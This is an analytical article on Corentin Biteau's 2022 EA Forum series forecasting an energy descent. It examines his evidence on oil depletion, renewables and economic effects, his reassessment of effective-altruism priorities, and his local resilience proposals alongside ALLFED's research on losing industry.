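# Corentin Biteau's proposals for how effective altruism should respond to energy descent

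## August 2022: the forecast of energy decline behind the proposals

Effective altruism (EA) is a social movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others as much as they can with their money and time. They put much of their intellectual effort into cause prioritization, which means comparing problems such as malaria, factory farming or engineered pandemics to decide where effort does the most good. They usually compare problems by scale, neglectedness and tractability (how far extra work would help). Many members also hold some version of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists worry particularly about existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential.

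Comparisons of this kind depend on assumptions about the future, usually that societies will grow richer and use more energy. On 31 August 2022, in *The great energy descent (short version)*, Corentin Biteau argued that these assumptions are probably wrong. Biteau, a French member of the movement who now posts as "CB" on its main discussion site, the EA Forum, forecast an energy descent, meaning a sustained decline over decades in the energy available to society. He asked the movement to rethink its priorities accordingly. Critics disputed the forecast, and Biteau later revised parts of it.

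### A non-specialist's synthesis

Biteau, a developer, had no background in energy. At first he assumed that depletion was a side issue and that the reason to switch to renewables was the climate. Three Frenchmen who speak about energy limits changed his mind: Jean-Marc Jancovici, an engineer who has popularized the subject in France, the economist Gaël Giraud, and Arthur Keller, who lectures on systemic risk. He also relied on the American writers Nate Hagens, a former Wall Street financier who made the film *The Great Simplification*, and Richard Heinberg of the Post Carbon Institute. He spent more than a year and hundreds of hours reading, but said he had done no calculations of his own. He aimed to collect the strongest arguments for one side. He also said he had gone back and forth on whether minerals were a serious constraint.

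The series, *The great energy descent*, has three posts. The first covers the decline of fossil fuels and the limits of their substitutes, the second the economic consequences and what they mean for EA causes, and the third what people could do and why so few anticipate the problem. A 140-page supplement accompanies the posts for readers who doubt a particular point. Biteau entered a short version in a contest for criticism of effective altruism, and it won a prize. Many people read only that version, which he thought the least convincing because it had so little data.

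### The easiest oil comes out first

Peak oil is the point at which oil production reaches its maximum and begins a lasting decline. *Peak oil and the low-carbon energy transition* (Delannoy et al., 2021) traces the idea's mixed record back to 1956, when the Shell geophysicist Marion King Hubbert predicted that production in the United States, excluding Alaska and Hawaii, would peak between 1965 and 1970, depending on how much oil was recoverable. It peaked in 1970. In 1998 two oil experts, Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère, applied Hubbert's method to the world and expected conventional oil to peak around 2005. The International Energy Agency (IEA) later accepted that conventional oil had peaked between 2005 and 2008. But total production kept rising because American companies learned to extract oil from shale, which earlier projections had mostly ignored, and the debate over peak oil subsided.

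Biteau conceded that many people had announced the peak too early. But he argued that companies extract oil from the large, cheap, accessible fields first, so what remains is smaller, deeper, more remote or of poorer quality. Heinberg (2015), in *MuseLetter #272*, had pointed to the same pressure on the industry, whose exploration and production costs were rising by nearly 11% a year. By 2022, Biteau wrote, new conventional discoveries were at their lowest in 70 years, and the world was extracting about three times as much oil as it found. Output from a shale well falls by 90% within three years. Of the three largest producers, Saudi Arabia had announced a peak for 2027 and Russia had said its own came in 2019. In the third, the United States, nearly two thirds of the energy executives polled by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas in 2020 thought production had peaked. The highest monthly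 output so far dated from November 2018, more than a year before the pandemic cut demand. On this account, fewer people would be able to afford oil each year, although it would not run out.

Depletion has a second cost, which production figures do not show. Companies use energy to drill, pump and process oil, and as the fields get worse they use more of it for each barrel. The standard measure is energy return on investment (EROI): energy delivered divided by the energy spent to obtain it. The share of gross output left over for the rest of society is then

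net share = 1 − 1/EROI

At an EROI of 10:1, 90% of the energy produced remains for other uses. At 2:1, only 50% does. The relation is far from linear, since a fall from 50:1 to 10:1 reduces the remaining share by eight percentage points, while a fall from 5:1 to 2:1 reduces it by thirty. A society could therefore lose most of its EROI without much noticing and then get into difficulty quickly. EROI also depends on which energy uses are counted, and a figure measured at the wellhead leaves out refining and delivery.

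Biteau took his numbers from Delannoy and colleagues, who applied EROI estimates for each type of oil to a commercial forecast of production up to 2050. They found that obtaining oil liquids took energy equal to 15.5% of what those liquids contain, an EROI of between 6:1 and 7:1. They expected the share to reach half by 2050, an EROI of 2:1. That would cut the net energy from oil by about two fifths even if production stayed the same. A companion estimate for natural gas rises from about 7% to 24%. Biteau wrote that 15% of "the energy" goes into extracting more energy, but the 15.5% estimate covers only oil. He also described shale oil as less energy-efficient than conventional oil, which fits poorly with the paper's inputs. Its middle estimate for shale is about 30:1, against 5:1 for tar sands and 1.4:1 for liquid fuel made from coal.

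### Why substitutes would come late

A decline in oil, and later in gas and coal, causes an energy descent only if nothing replaces them in time. Biteau accepted that solar and wind power were growing fast and getting cheaper, but he had doubts about their scale. Between 2009 and 2019, renewables grew by almost 5% a year and fossil fuels by 1.7%, but fossil fuels supplied so much more energy to begin with that they still grew more in absolute terms. Renewables had so far added to the world's energy supply without replacing other sources.

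He saw three obstacles to going faster. The first was metal. Batteries, turbines, panels and grids need a lot of it, and mining takes more energy per tonne as ore grades fall, so an energy shortage would lead to a shortage of the materials needed to produce energy. The second was time. He cited an IEA average of 16.5 years between discovering a deposit and mining it, 10 to 15 years for a nuclear plant, and 50 to 70 years for past energy transitions. The third was that industry uses fossil fuels to make the substitutes. Diesel trucks move the ore and the turbine parts, and coal and gas supply the heat for steel and cement. Solar panels and wind turbines produce electricity, which makes up only about a fifth of final energy consumption. Hydrogen could fill some of the gap, but by Biteau's figures only about 38% of the energy used to make it ends up doing useful work.

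Biteau based his estimate of what replacing fossil fuels would take on a Geological Survey of Finland study, *Assessment of the Extra Capacity Required of Alternative Energy Electrical Power Systems* (Michaux, 2021), which he called the most complete overview he had found. Michaux started with what fossil fuels were used for in 2018: the distance driven by each class of vehicle, the buildings heated with gas, the steel made with coal and the electricity generated. He calculated that the replacements would need an additional 37,670.6 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year. Dividing that among solar, wind, hydroelectric, nuclear and other plants in their 2018 proportions, he estimated that 221,594 new power stations would be needed, compared with the 46,423 that existed worldwide in 2018, including fossil fuel plants.

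The number of new plants makes the task look larger than the amount of new electricity does. The world generated 26,614 TWh of electricity in 2018, according to the Geological Survey of Finland's *It's time to wake up* (2022), a slide presentation of the study. The added electricity would be about 1.4 times that output, but the number of added plants would be nearly five times the existing fleet, because the average new plant in the calculation would produce less than a third as much as the average plant did in 2018.

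The claim that the metals do not exist depends mostly on Michaux's four-week storage buffer. He assumed that a grid running on solar and wind power needs this much storage to get through a northern winter, and that lithium-ion batteries would provide it, though he wrote that the buffer's proper size was open to discussion. The buffer and the vehicles together would need 2.78 billion tonnes of batteries, for which known reserves would supply only about 21% of the nickel and 23% of the lithium. The vehicles account for roughly a tenth of that mass. On their own they would use a little under half of the known nickel and lithium reserves, although cobalt would still run short. The Geological Survey of Finland's *There are bottlenecks in raw materials supply chain*, a follow-up to the study, describes the calculations as preliminary and as a picture of 2018.

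Biteau adopted the study's broad conclusion that renewables could not replace the fossil fuel system for everyone within a few decades and that societies might have to reduce their demand for resources of all kinds.

### Why high prices would not pay for the replacement

Biteau thought high prices would do less to relieve energy scarcity in future than they had in the past, because there is a limit to what buyers can pay. Economists would naturally expect scarcity to raise prices, and high prices to pay for new supply, better technology and substitutes. Biteau agreed that this had happened before, for instance after the oil shocks of the 1970s, when high prices financed drilling in Alaska and the North Sea. But in his view, as energy gets more expensive, households and firms cut other spending and the economy goes into recession. Demand then falls and the price of energy falls with it, often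 below what the next expensive oil field or hydrogen-fired smelter needs to break even. Investors who have seen this happen become reluctant to finance plants that take 30 years to pay off. He therefore expected prices to swing between too high for consumers and too low for producers, rather than climb steadily and give everyone time to adapt.

As evidence, he cited a rule of thumb that over the previous 50 years, a recession had followed whenever the cost of energy reached about 8–10% of GDP. He also said that a spike in oil prices had preceded or accompanied 10 of the 12 American recessions since the Second World War, and that oil had played a large part in the financial crisis of 2008, after its price rose from $20 to $140 a barrel in six years. These episodes are few and most also had other causes, so reaching the threshold is better treated as a warning of recession than as proof that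 one will follow.

He contrasted this ceiling with an estimate from the research firm BloombergNEF that the energy transition could require as much as $173 trillion of investment over three decades, and he compared that total with 2019 world GDP of $87 trillion. The investment would average about $5.8 trillion a year, or between 6 and 7% of 2019 GDP, which is very large but less startling than the comparison with a single year's output suggests.

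Biteau disagreed on this step with his most expert reviewer, Dave Denkenberger, a co-founder of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), an EA-linked organization that studies how to feed everyone after a global catastrophe. Denkenberger expected that once a technology was on the market at all, the enormous profits available in a shortage would get it built at scale. Biteau thought that a technology still marginal after decades of research was probably marginal for good reasons.

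### From less energy to lower output

If energy supply shrinks, the damage depends on how much economic output relies on energy. Economists speak of decoupling when output grows faster than energy use (relative decoupling) or grows while energy use falls (absolute decoupling). Biteau argued that the world as a whole had achieved only relative decoupling, and that energy use had fallen in some rich countries partly because their factories had moved abroad. He also wrote that halving the energy supply would cut transport and manufacturing by close to half, whereas economists often assume it would reduce output by only 2–3% because energy makes up around 5% of GDP.

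Biteau quantified the decline using MEDEAS, an integrated assessment model, which links the economy, energy system and climate in a computer model to produce long-run scenarios. He complained that most such models leave out limits on fossil fuels and minerals and largely assume economic growth. Delannoy, Auzanneau and colleagues later made much the same complaint in *Emerging consensus on net energy paves the way for improved integrated assessment* (2023), though its 22 signatories all work on net energy and share the premise. In MEDEAS, GDP is held back when energy supply falls short of demand. Biteau reproduced four runs of the model: one with both energy limits and climate damage, one with each alone, and one with neither. Energy use and GDP per person kept rising only in the run with neither. In the other three, they levelled off and then declined.

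In *MEDEAS*, Capellán-Pérez, de Blas and colleagues (2020) acknowledged that their model's results were far more worrying than conventional projections, but considered them more realistic. Denkenberger thought the model was too pessimistic about efficiency and the growth of renewables. Its designers also built in the assumption that scarce energy restrains output, so its runs can show how large that effect might be, but are weak evidence that it exists.

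Lower output would strain institutions designed for growth. Borrowers repay loans out of future income, so a long contraction would bring defaults and perhaps bank failures. In a leaked study that Biteau quoted at length, the German armed forces described an economic tipping point: once companies and savers expect the economy to keep shrinking, they stop investing, and financial markets can fail altogether. Trade would also suffer, because ships and trucks run on oil and long supply chains depend on bank credit. Biteau worried most about food. American farming and food distribution use about ten calories of fossil fuel for each calorie eaten, and around four billion people depend on synthetic fertilizer, nearly all of it made from natural gas.

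### How likely, and how severe

In the short version, Biteau put the probability of an energy descent in the coming decades above 85%. In the longer posts, he broke the forecast into parts and warned that he had little practice assigning probabilities.

| Biteau's statement in 2022 | His probability |
| --- | --- |
| Oil production had already peaked in 2018 | 50% |
| Oil production peaks before 2030 | 70% |
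| Fossil fuels taken together peak before 2050 | 93% |
| Renewables and nuclear power cannot grow fast enough to make up for the decline | 95% |
| Total energy production starts to decline before 2050 | 90% |
| A long-term energy descent causes a long-term recession | 95% |
| All societies suffer a sudden collapse within the century | 20% |

Biteau's figures are reasonably consistent. Multiplying the 93% for a fossil peak by the 95% for inadequate substitutes gives 88%, close to both of his overall estimates. The result depends heavily on the second figure. A reader who accepted everything he wrote about oil but gave renewables and nuclear power an even chance of keeping up would arrive at less than 50%.

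The last row reflects a distinction between collapse and energy descent. Biteau defined collapse as a rapid, lasting loss of a society's economic and political functions, which he called a "Mad Max" scenario. An energy descent could instead unfold over decades while governments ration fuel, people change how they live and institutions adjust. He did not expect a smooth decline, and gave a 70% chance of a major financial crisis caused by energy within ten years. But he took the 20% figure for general collapse from Hagens, who thought societies were more likely to reorganize than fall apart. Biteau expected the outcome to differ between countries, depending a good deal on social cohesion and on what people had prepared.

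## August 2022: what effective altruists should prioritize if energy declines

Biteau judged each EA cause mainly by how much energy it needs before it produces benefits, and how long that energy supply would have to last. Projects that would help only after centuries of industrial growth lose most of their value under this test, but work that helps someone within a few years does not. He presented the results as a first pass and asked specialists in each field to redo them.

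### Which causes gain and which lose

Biteau thought energy decline would leave work on farmed animals as valuable as before, because an animal kept out of a factory farm this year avoids that suffering whatever happens to the energy supply later. Eating less meat would also free crops for people when fertilizer and diesel run short, since about 41% of cereals go to farmed animals. He warned that farmers without fuel may go back to using working animals, and he wanted research into alternatives or at least into acceptable conditions for them.

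Research on catastrophes would also become more important, especially work on feeding everyone when industry fails. But Biteau objected to grading catastrophes by whether industrial civilization could recover. He doubted that the survivors of a collapse could rebuild, because they would no longer have easily accessible fossil fuels, and thought that if they did rebuild, they would meet the same energy limits again. Researchers usually class a collapse that most people survive as a global catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of serious harm worldwide whether or not humanity recovers. A longtermist who accepts Biteau's reasoning could conclude that if recovery is impossible, the same collapse might permanently destroy most of humanity's potential, which would make preventing it much more important.

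Biteau argued that limited fossil fuels make the worst climate outcomes less likely. The most pessimistic scenario of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assumes a sixfold increase in coal consumption, which he thought reserves could not support. He wrote that models with more realistic reserves pointed to warming of between 2 and 3°C. However, he also cited a 2016 study by Capellán-Pérez and colleagues that took fossil fuel reserves into account and, by his summary, still found a 63% chance of 3°C and a 15% chance of 5°C by 2100. He replied that a rapid energy descent would make 5°C much less likely. It probably would, but this relies on the same fast decline that he expected to do the most damage to food and trade. Fuel shortages might also spare forests and fisheries, unless countries clear land to grow biofuels.

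Biteau had doubts about global health and poverty programmes that aim at economic growth, because the gains might not last. He also asked for research on whether existing programmes push people towards cities, industry and other ways of living that depend on fossil fuels. He thought some populations that use little energy could cope better with a decline than rich ones, because they still have the skills to do so.

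This part of the reassessment is the least convincing, because living on little energy already kills people. In *Effective Energy Altruism*, an unfinished draft from about 2018, Ackva, Laskowski and Defard wrote that almost 3 billion people cooked with biomass such as wood, about a billion had no electricity, and burning fossil fuels and biomass caused over six million premature deaths. A programme that makes a family better off for twenty years also does a great deal of good, even if growth then stops. When a reader of *The great energy descent* suggested building renewables in poor countries first, because they could supply all the energy those countries now consume, Biteau agreed and explained that he had been thinking of rich countries.

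He marked down four causes because they assume plentiful energy far into the future: asteroid defence, space exploration, cultured meat (grown from animal cells in tanks) and reducing the suffering of wild animals. He wrote that the last of these really saddened him. The grouping is coarse, because a telescope survey of asteroids or a field study of disease in wild animals uses very little energy. Only the later steps, such as deflecting an asteroid or intervening across whole ecosystems, need an industrial society. Cultured meat could also do most of its good early, if it became cheap within twenty years and changed what people were used to eating.

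Biteau applied the same reasoning to EA itself. He expected a society with less energy to support fewer service workers, including scientists and developers like him, so the movement might not survive in its present form. He concluded that members should do as much good as they can now, while they still have the means. That counts against investing money to give away decades later, a strategy some longtermists favour.

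### Plans that assume centuries of growth

Longtermists often start from the number of people who could live in the future, which is large if humanity stays on Earth and enormous if people settle other star systems. In *The great energy descent (short version)*, Biteau mainly challenged the assumption behind the larger number, that past growth will continue and the future will be what he called an "extended present". He had come to believe that every civilization grows, peaks and declines, and saw no reason why industrial civilization would be an exception.

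He gave a 99% probability that humans will never settle another solar system. It is worth checking how much of that figure comes from the energy forecast. The chance of settlement is made up of two parts:

P(settlement) = P(descent) × P(settlement if descent) + P(no descent) × P(settlement if no descent)

Biteau's overall estimate of the chance of settlement is 1%. If the chance of descent is 85% and a descent rules out settlement altogether, the whole 1% comes from the 15% chance of no descent. The chance of settlement without a descent is then 0.01/0.15, or about 7%, and it is lower if settlement remains possible after a descent. (With the 90% he gave elsewhere for total energy production starting to fall before 2050, the upper limit is 10%.) So Biteau must have thought that even a world that avoids the decline would very probably stay in its own solar system. His forecast of decline lowers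 the chance from about 7% to 1%, but he needs other reasons to start as low as 7%.

Biteau argued that chemical rockets are already close to their maximum speed, so travel between stars would need a breakthrough such as fusion or antimatter propulsion. Asteroids and other planets have less concentrated ores than Earth, so the travellers would have to bring almost everything from home. He also doubted that a society short of resources would commit to a decades-long trip with very uncertain benefits. He was not sure that growth could last even a few decades, let alone the few centuries in which growth and invention are usually expected to solve such problems. Energy therefore remains relevant in the longer term, since a society that avoids an energy decline before 2050 could still face one in 2150.

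Biteau also suggested that energy limits might explain the Fermi paradox, which is that astronomers see no sign of other civilizations even though the galaxy has so many stars. Perhaps other species also found a store of concentrated fuel and used it up within a few centuries. The paradox is only weak evidence for such limits, because it has many other possible explanations, including that intelligent life is extremely rare.

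Denkenberger, Biteau's reviewer from ALLFED, expected the world to reach rich-country wealth and expand into space within the next few centuries. In the comments on the short version, he estimated that energy makes up about 8% of the world economy. If that share doubled over 30 years, annual growth of about 2% would fall by roughly 0.3 percentage points. Growth would therefore slow but not end, though the calculation assumes that energy prices would rise gradually, which Biteau denied.

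A reader who accepts a 1% chance of settling the galaxy could still prioritize that future. If a settled galaxy would contain a million times as much value as a future confined to Earth, a 1% chance of it would be worth 10,000 times as much as a certain future on Earth. Someone who maximizes expected value should then let that chance dominate their decisions. Biteau knew this argument, and answered in *The great energy descent* that he did not think expansion into the galaxy was realistic.

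That answer is incomplete if the probability is 1%, since people routinely insure against less likely events. Biteau would need either a far smaller probability or a reason to reject expected-value reasoning for small chances of huge benefits. Many philosophers are uneasy about such reasoning, but usually when the probabilities are much lower than 1%. His numbers also create a difficulty for his advice on energy, because if humans can settle other stars only if energy stays abundant, a longtermist who cares mostly about settlement has a strong reason to keep it abundant.

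### Artificial intelligence before or after the decline

Biteau thought that an energy descent would change little for AI if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, was likely within ten years. If AGI took longer, the decline could interfere with its development. He was concerned about money and chips rather than electricity, since AI used a very small fraction of the world's energy. Severe financial crises would leave companies with less to invest, and they would first cut whatever had no immediate payback. Chip factories depend on long supply chains, and a one-minute blackout can ruin a process that took weeks. He added that a delay might be good news, since some AI researchers were pessimistic about where their field was heading.

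The ten years end in August 2032. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of Google DeepMind, both think AGI is likely before then, though their forecasts are hardly independent because they come from the same company. Companies have kept adding AI chips rapidly, and Biteau's mechanism would work only if financing or chip production faltered badly.

If Hassabis and Legg are right, the energy descent will probably come too late to prevent AGI. A crash could still come first, since Biteau thought a major energy-driven financial crisis was likely by 2032. AGI could also change the energy forecast he started from, either by speeding up research on batteries, mining or fusion, or by pushing up demand for energy faster than supply can grow.

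### Would more energy make humanity safer?

Biteau's most contentious advice was that effective altruists should spend only limited effort on increasing the energy supply. He labelled this part of *The great energy descent* personal opinion. He argued that governments and companies were already pursuing new sources and had a growing financial incentive to do so. New supply would probably delay the decline by only a few decades, while pollution and species loss worsened and factory farming continued at its current scale. High-tech sources also depend on long supply chains, and nuclear plants become dangerous in wartime. If people did develop new sources, he wanted them to be local, repairable and resilient.

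He then made the much stronger claim that infinite energy would leave humanity worse off. Following Heinberg, he thought that people already have more power than they can handle safely. He cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about a 1 in 6 chance of catastrophe, while noting that other estimates ran from 1% to 50%. He argued that more energy would give people more time to develop dangerous AI and engineered pathogens, and would do more damage to the environment. He kept this view after becoming more optimistic about renewables, writing in a later comment on the short version that a successful transition "isn't necessarily good news".

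Ord's estimate does not fit this use very well. Biteau presented it as the chance of extinction, but it covers every kind of existential catastrophe over the next century, including a collapse that people survive but never recover from. More than half of the risk Ord estimated comes from AI, which he put at about 1 in 10. If AGI arrives before energy becomes scarce, limiting the energy supply would do little to reduce that part of the risk.

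The advice also rests on two arguments that weaken each other. The first is that so many others already work on energy that a small movement can add almost nothing. The second is that the movement's work could raise the risk of extinction or prolong factory farming. Effort that adds almost nothing can hardly do such harm, and if it made enough difference to be dangerous, it could also help people who lack energy. The first argument, from neglectedness, is more useful to a donor, and it can be checked.

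Ackva and colleagues disagreed. They called energy innovation "severely neglected" compared with the size of the problem and with other climate policies, and argued that the neglect would not correct itself. Energy is a commodity, so producers earn little extra for making it cleaner. A few large firms with long investment horizons dominate many markets, and interest groups lobby for subsidies to deploy existing technologies. Building more of today's equipment makes it cheaper but does not replace the research that leads to new kinds. They recommended that most people fund or start advocacy organizations, because companies and laboratories need more money than individual donors can provide. Both views can be true, since energy receives a great deal of money but little of it goes to the research that Ackva and colleagues had in mind.

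They argued for low-carbon abundance because it addresses climate change, air pollution and energy poverty together. Burning more fossil fuel would relieve energy poverty but worsen climate change and pollution, while restricting energy would help with those two but leave billions of people poor. Even a shrinking economy would need clean energy to stop adding to warming. They considered the strategy robust because cheap clean energy would be worth having even if technology improved faster than they expected or it was already too late to prevent much of the climate damage. That does not answer Biteau's worry, because a society can build weapons and factory farms with clean energy as easily as with coal.

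A writer on the EA Forum argued against Biteau's view of factory farming. The writer conceded that cheap energy made industrial animal farming possible, but pointed out that engines also freed millions of animals from hauling, milling and pumping. The writer thought factory farming would end when substitutes became cheaper and better than meat, and that developing and producing them would take a lot of energy, so anything that slowed the growth of the energy supply would prolong the suffering of farmed animals. A critic replied that meat alternatives, including cultured meat, already need less energy than meat. The writer agreed that this seemed true of many plant-based products, but thought it was uncertain for cultured meat and some kinds of fermentation.

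If the critic is right, scarcity would favour the substitutes, which would strengthen Biteau's position. But his position also depends on expensive energy reducing the number of farmed animals, and it might not. Higher feed prices could push shoppers from beef to chicken, which takes less feed per kilogram but far more animals. Neither side has shown which effect would be larger.

Scarcity could also make humanity less safe. Biteau wrote in the short version that man-made extinction risks are a problem only in a very energy-intensive society, but he also warned there that crises reduce trust and make cooperation and long-term planning harder, and that failing harvests tend to cause civil conflicts, which can spread between states. Elsewhere in the series he described wars over oil fields, exporters keeping their fuel for themselves, and voters turning to authoritarian leaders. Nuclear arsenals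 already exist, and governments would be among the last to lose their fuel, so for several decades countries could still have nuclear weapons while cooperating less to prevent their use.

After that the risk might fall, if people could no longer maintain such weapons or the laboratories that work on dangerous pathogens. A poorer society would also be less able to deflect an asteroid. Biteau accepted this but thought human activity was the greater danger. His claim is therefore more plausible for the distant future than for the transition, the period that people alive now can do most about. His wording in the short version was also more cautious than the remark about infinite energy, as he was not sure that a decline "should be prevented at all costs".

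### A request for forecasts

Biteau wanted effective altruists to produce better forecasts of energy and other resources, partly because he distrusted the official data. Members of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, receive export quotas in proportion to their proven reserves, so they have a reason to report high figures. In *The great energy descent*, he noted that Saudi Arabia's reported reserves have barely changed since 1990, despite decades of production and no major discoveries. The oil industry uses private estimates that most researchers can't afford.

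In the short version, Biteau proposed a forecasting tournament, in which participants assign probabilities to precisely worded questions and organizers score them once the answers are known. The tournament would begin with important indicators. Once someone had defined "energy descent" precisely, forecasters could estimate the probability of the whole scenario.

Biteau does not specify whether his figure of more than 85% is the probability that energy falls in total or per person, whether energy means the amount extracted or the amount that reaches users, or how long the fall has to last. With a growing population, energy per person could decline for decades while the total kept rising. Two forecasters who agreed about future energy production could therefore give very different probabilities if they defined decline differently.

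A tournament would also need questions that resolve soon, because no one can score a forecast for 2050 until then. Some of Biteau's statements could be used, such as the even chance he gave that oil production had already peaked in 2018. A new annual production record would immediately show that it had not. Questions about how quickly electric trucks replace diesel ones, or how much steel companies make without coal, would test whether substitutes can grow fast enough, which is the step that most affects his overall probability.

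## Preparing for lower energy: the resilience proposals and existing work on catastrophes

Biteau thought that, ideally, governments would ration fossil fuels before they became scarce. They would limit inessential uses such as flights, SUVs and single-use plastic, perhaps with a very high tax, so that hospitals, tractors and public transport could keep running, and they would put the savings into alternatives. He believed a serious effort could make the transition smooth, but he did not expect governments to attempt it.

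### Why governments would not ration early

His reasons in *The great energy descent* were mostly political. Pensions, tax revenue and debt repayment depend on growth, and using much less energy would mean giving up growth, at least for a while. Politicians face an election within a few years, while the benefits of saving fuel would take decades to arrive. If one country saved fuel, others would burn it and gain a competitive advantage. Voters also punish leaders for expensive energy. Governments in Bolivia and Nigeria tried to end fuel subsidies and backed down after protests and strikes, and a rise in fuel tax set off the yellow vest protests in France. Jimmy Carter warned Americans about energy in 1977 and failed to win re-election.

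These cases show that people resent higher prices. They provide less evidence about rationing, which guarantees everyone a share. Carter also had other troubles, including inflation and the hostage crisis in Iran. Biteau also cited the Energy Charter Treaty, under which companies can sue governments for lost profits, and the $50 billion award against Russia in the Yukos case. But that award concerned the dismantling of an oil company, not energy saving. In July 2022, a month before Biteau posted, European Union governments agreed to cut gas use by 15% ahead of the winter. They did so only after Russia had reduced its deliveries, which fits his view that governments wait for serious consequences. The agreement suggests that governments may be able to plan months ahead, but it isn't evidence that they can plan decades ahead.

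Biteau looked for work that could start without a national change of course. States and markets seemed too big to transform, so he suggested beginning with "territories", meaning towns and regions. Local officials who didn't believe in peak oil might still support local farming because it creates jobs, or because another pandemic could block imports from China. Officials who refused could still adopt a tested practice later, when they needed it. His example was a local currency that holds up better than the national one in a financial crisis.

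### What he proposed

Biteau called his list "rather tentative" and gave no cost-effectiveness estimates, which he said he lacked the skills to make.

Many of Biteau's resilience proposals concern food. He wanted research on growing food with less fuel and gas, including a method Denkenberger had studied for making nitrogen fertilizer on the farm with solar electricity. He also wanted regions to grow more of what they eat, since trucks bring in nearly everything. In the comments on *The great energy descent (short version)*, he said French cities are only about 2% self-sufficient in food. Some of the shortfall exists because farms near a city sell their produce elsewhere, and these farms could feed the city in a crisis. But many regions specialize. The area around Bordeaux, for example, mostly produces wine. With less machinery, more people would have to farm, and they would need training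 first. He favoured more plant-based diets partly because some of the crops saved could be used for truck fuel or industrial heat.

Local production has a drawback that Biteau did not discuss. Trade protects a region when its own harvest fails, so a region that fed itself and had given up its trading links would be safer from a diesel shortage but more exposed to drought. It would be better off if it could grow basic foods and still had the option of buying them.

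Biteau wanted stocks of essentials, such as chlorine for drinking water, and a rationing system ready for sudden shortages. Preparing such a system is politically much easier than imposing one, so the proposal is consistent with his pessimism about governments. People would also need to know the plan, or they might panic.

Biteau hoped engineers would develop tools that people can make and repair without long supply chains, such as stoves, water purifiers, windmills and farm implements. People would also need instructions for making soap, basic medicines or an insulated house before a crisis, stored on something more durable than a hard drive. Efficiency can work against this aim, because a machine full of electronics may use less fuel but be impossible to repair when parts stop arriving.

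The remaining proposals concern local democracy and mental health. Biteau thought democracy might work better where everyone knows their elected officials, and he pointed to traditions of local self-government such as the libertarian municipalism of the American writer Murray Bookchin. He warned that outsiders would not succeed without local leaders. He also asked for mental health support, since people who expect their lives to keep improving may take decline very badly, especially if they have no strong community or religion. He had found that working on energy descent helped. These proposals are much vaguer than those on food, and it would be hard to tell whether money spent on them had achieved anything.

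### ALLFED's research on losing industry

ALLFED was the only EA organization Biteau knew of that was working on how to feed everyone without industry. Its researchers study what would happen if, for example, a solar storm, a cyberattack or nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere disabled electricity grids around the world. Their suggestions include eating seaweed and protein extracted from leaves, giving people the crops now fed to animals, fitting cargo ships with kites, and using shortwave radio to tell people what to do.

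The best estimate of the damage to farming comes from *The fragile state of industrial agriculture* (2023), by Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, including Denkenberger. They used a generalized linear model, a statistical method that relates an outcome to several factors at once, to estimate yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat after farmers lost inputs such as fertilizer, pesticides and machinery. In the first year, with farmers rationing their remaining stocks, yields would fall by 15% to 37%, depending on the crop. ALLFED's *Catastrophic risks to food* estimates that a total collapse of industrial output would reduce staple foods by up to 48%.

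These estimates could understate the losses. *Simulating potential yield if industry is disabled*, an earlier thesis that took the same approach, left out some crucial factors because no data existed, so its author considered the results optimistic. According to Advanced Science News' *Just how secure is the global food supply?*, the researchers wanted better data on the missing factors and on how trade and the economy would react.

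The estimates allow a rough check on the proposal to change diets. Biteau wrote that about 41% of cereals go to farmed animals, which leaves 59% for everything else. If the cereal harvest fell by 37%, the remaining 63% would cover those other uses as long as no grain went to animals, but a 48% fall would leave too little. People would also lose most of their meat, milk and eggs. The grain would still have to be transported, which was the step that worried Biteau most and which a yield model leaves out.

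Partial losses are closer to what Biteau forecast. *Global industrial disruption following nuclear war*, a preprint, estimates that industrial output would fall by about 58% in each of the two main countries at war, one of them Russia, and by at least 20% worldwide once the effects on trade are included. Financial contagion would increase these losses. ALLFED's fundraising post from November 2025, *Support ALLFED at a critical juncture for global food resilience*, describes its median scenario for a full nuclear war between NATO and Russia, in which a third to a half of the world's industry is disrupted. The resulting shortage of farm inputs reduces yields by about 20%, on top of a 35% loss caused by the colder climate.

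### Is preparation worth the money?

In *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues compared spending about $40 million on preparing for such a loss with spending on AGI safety. They used a Monte Carlo model, which draws random values for the uncertain inputs many thousands of times and records how often each option comes out ahead. They were 50% to 88% confident that the preparation would do more good per dollar. AGI safety came out ahead only when they set four inputs in one version of the model, or seven in another, to pessimistic values at once. They still thought AGI safety was more important overall and deserved more money in total.

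The result is less solid than the percentages suggest. A Monte Carlo model combines the modellers' uncertainties, but it cannot correct inputs that are wrong. One version relied partly on a poll of people at an EA conference. Denkenberger also co-founded the organization that would do much of the work.

Outside evaluators disagree widely about the value of work like ALLFED's, as its own fundraising post shows. Nuño Sempere disagreed strongly with ALLFED's estimates, including the likelihood of cost overruns and how much its work would help in a disaster, although he found the case for having such an organization relatively solid. Vasco Grilo guessed that ALLFED's cost-effectiveness was within the same order of magnitude as that of the top charities of GiveWell, an evaluator that mostly recommends global health programmes. The research group CEARCH put policy advocacy at around 30 times a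 typical GiveWell recommendation. Marie Buhl of Rethink Priorities estimated that demonstrating how to scale up food production quickly would cost $260 million for each 0.01 percentage point of existential risk it removed, with a 70% confidence interval of $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. Grilo, CEARCH and Buhl were all considering famine after soot or ash blocks sunlight, so a donor cannot simply apply their figures to an energy shortage.

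### A sudden shock and a slow decline

ALLFED plans mostly for disasters that happen within days, while an energy descent could take decades. If energy supply falls by 2% a year, the share left after *t* years is

share left = 0.98^t

Supply is then down by about 10% after five years and 33% after twenty. ALLFED also studies a sudden 10% loss of industry. The five-year decline is equally large, but it gives farmers several planting seasons to adjust and governments time to decide who gets fuel first. Denkenberger stressed this difference in speed when he and Biteau argued about the economy.

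The difference between a sudden cutoff and a gradual decline matters most for oil stocks. A commenter on the short version, Robin, pointed out that every European country still held more than 61 days' worth of oil, measured by consumption or imports. If all diesel deliveries stopped, a stock covering 61 days of normal use would keep trucks moving for two months, or longer with rationing. If supply instead fell by 2% a year, the same stock would cover the shortfall for three years and run out in the fourth. Covering it for twenty years would take about 3.7 years' worth of the original supply, far more than anyone stores.

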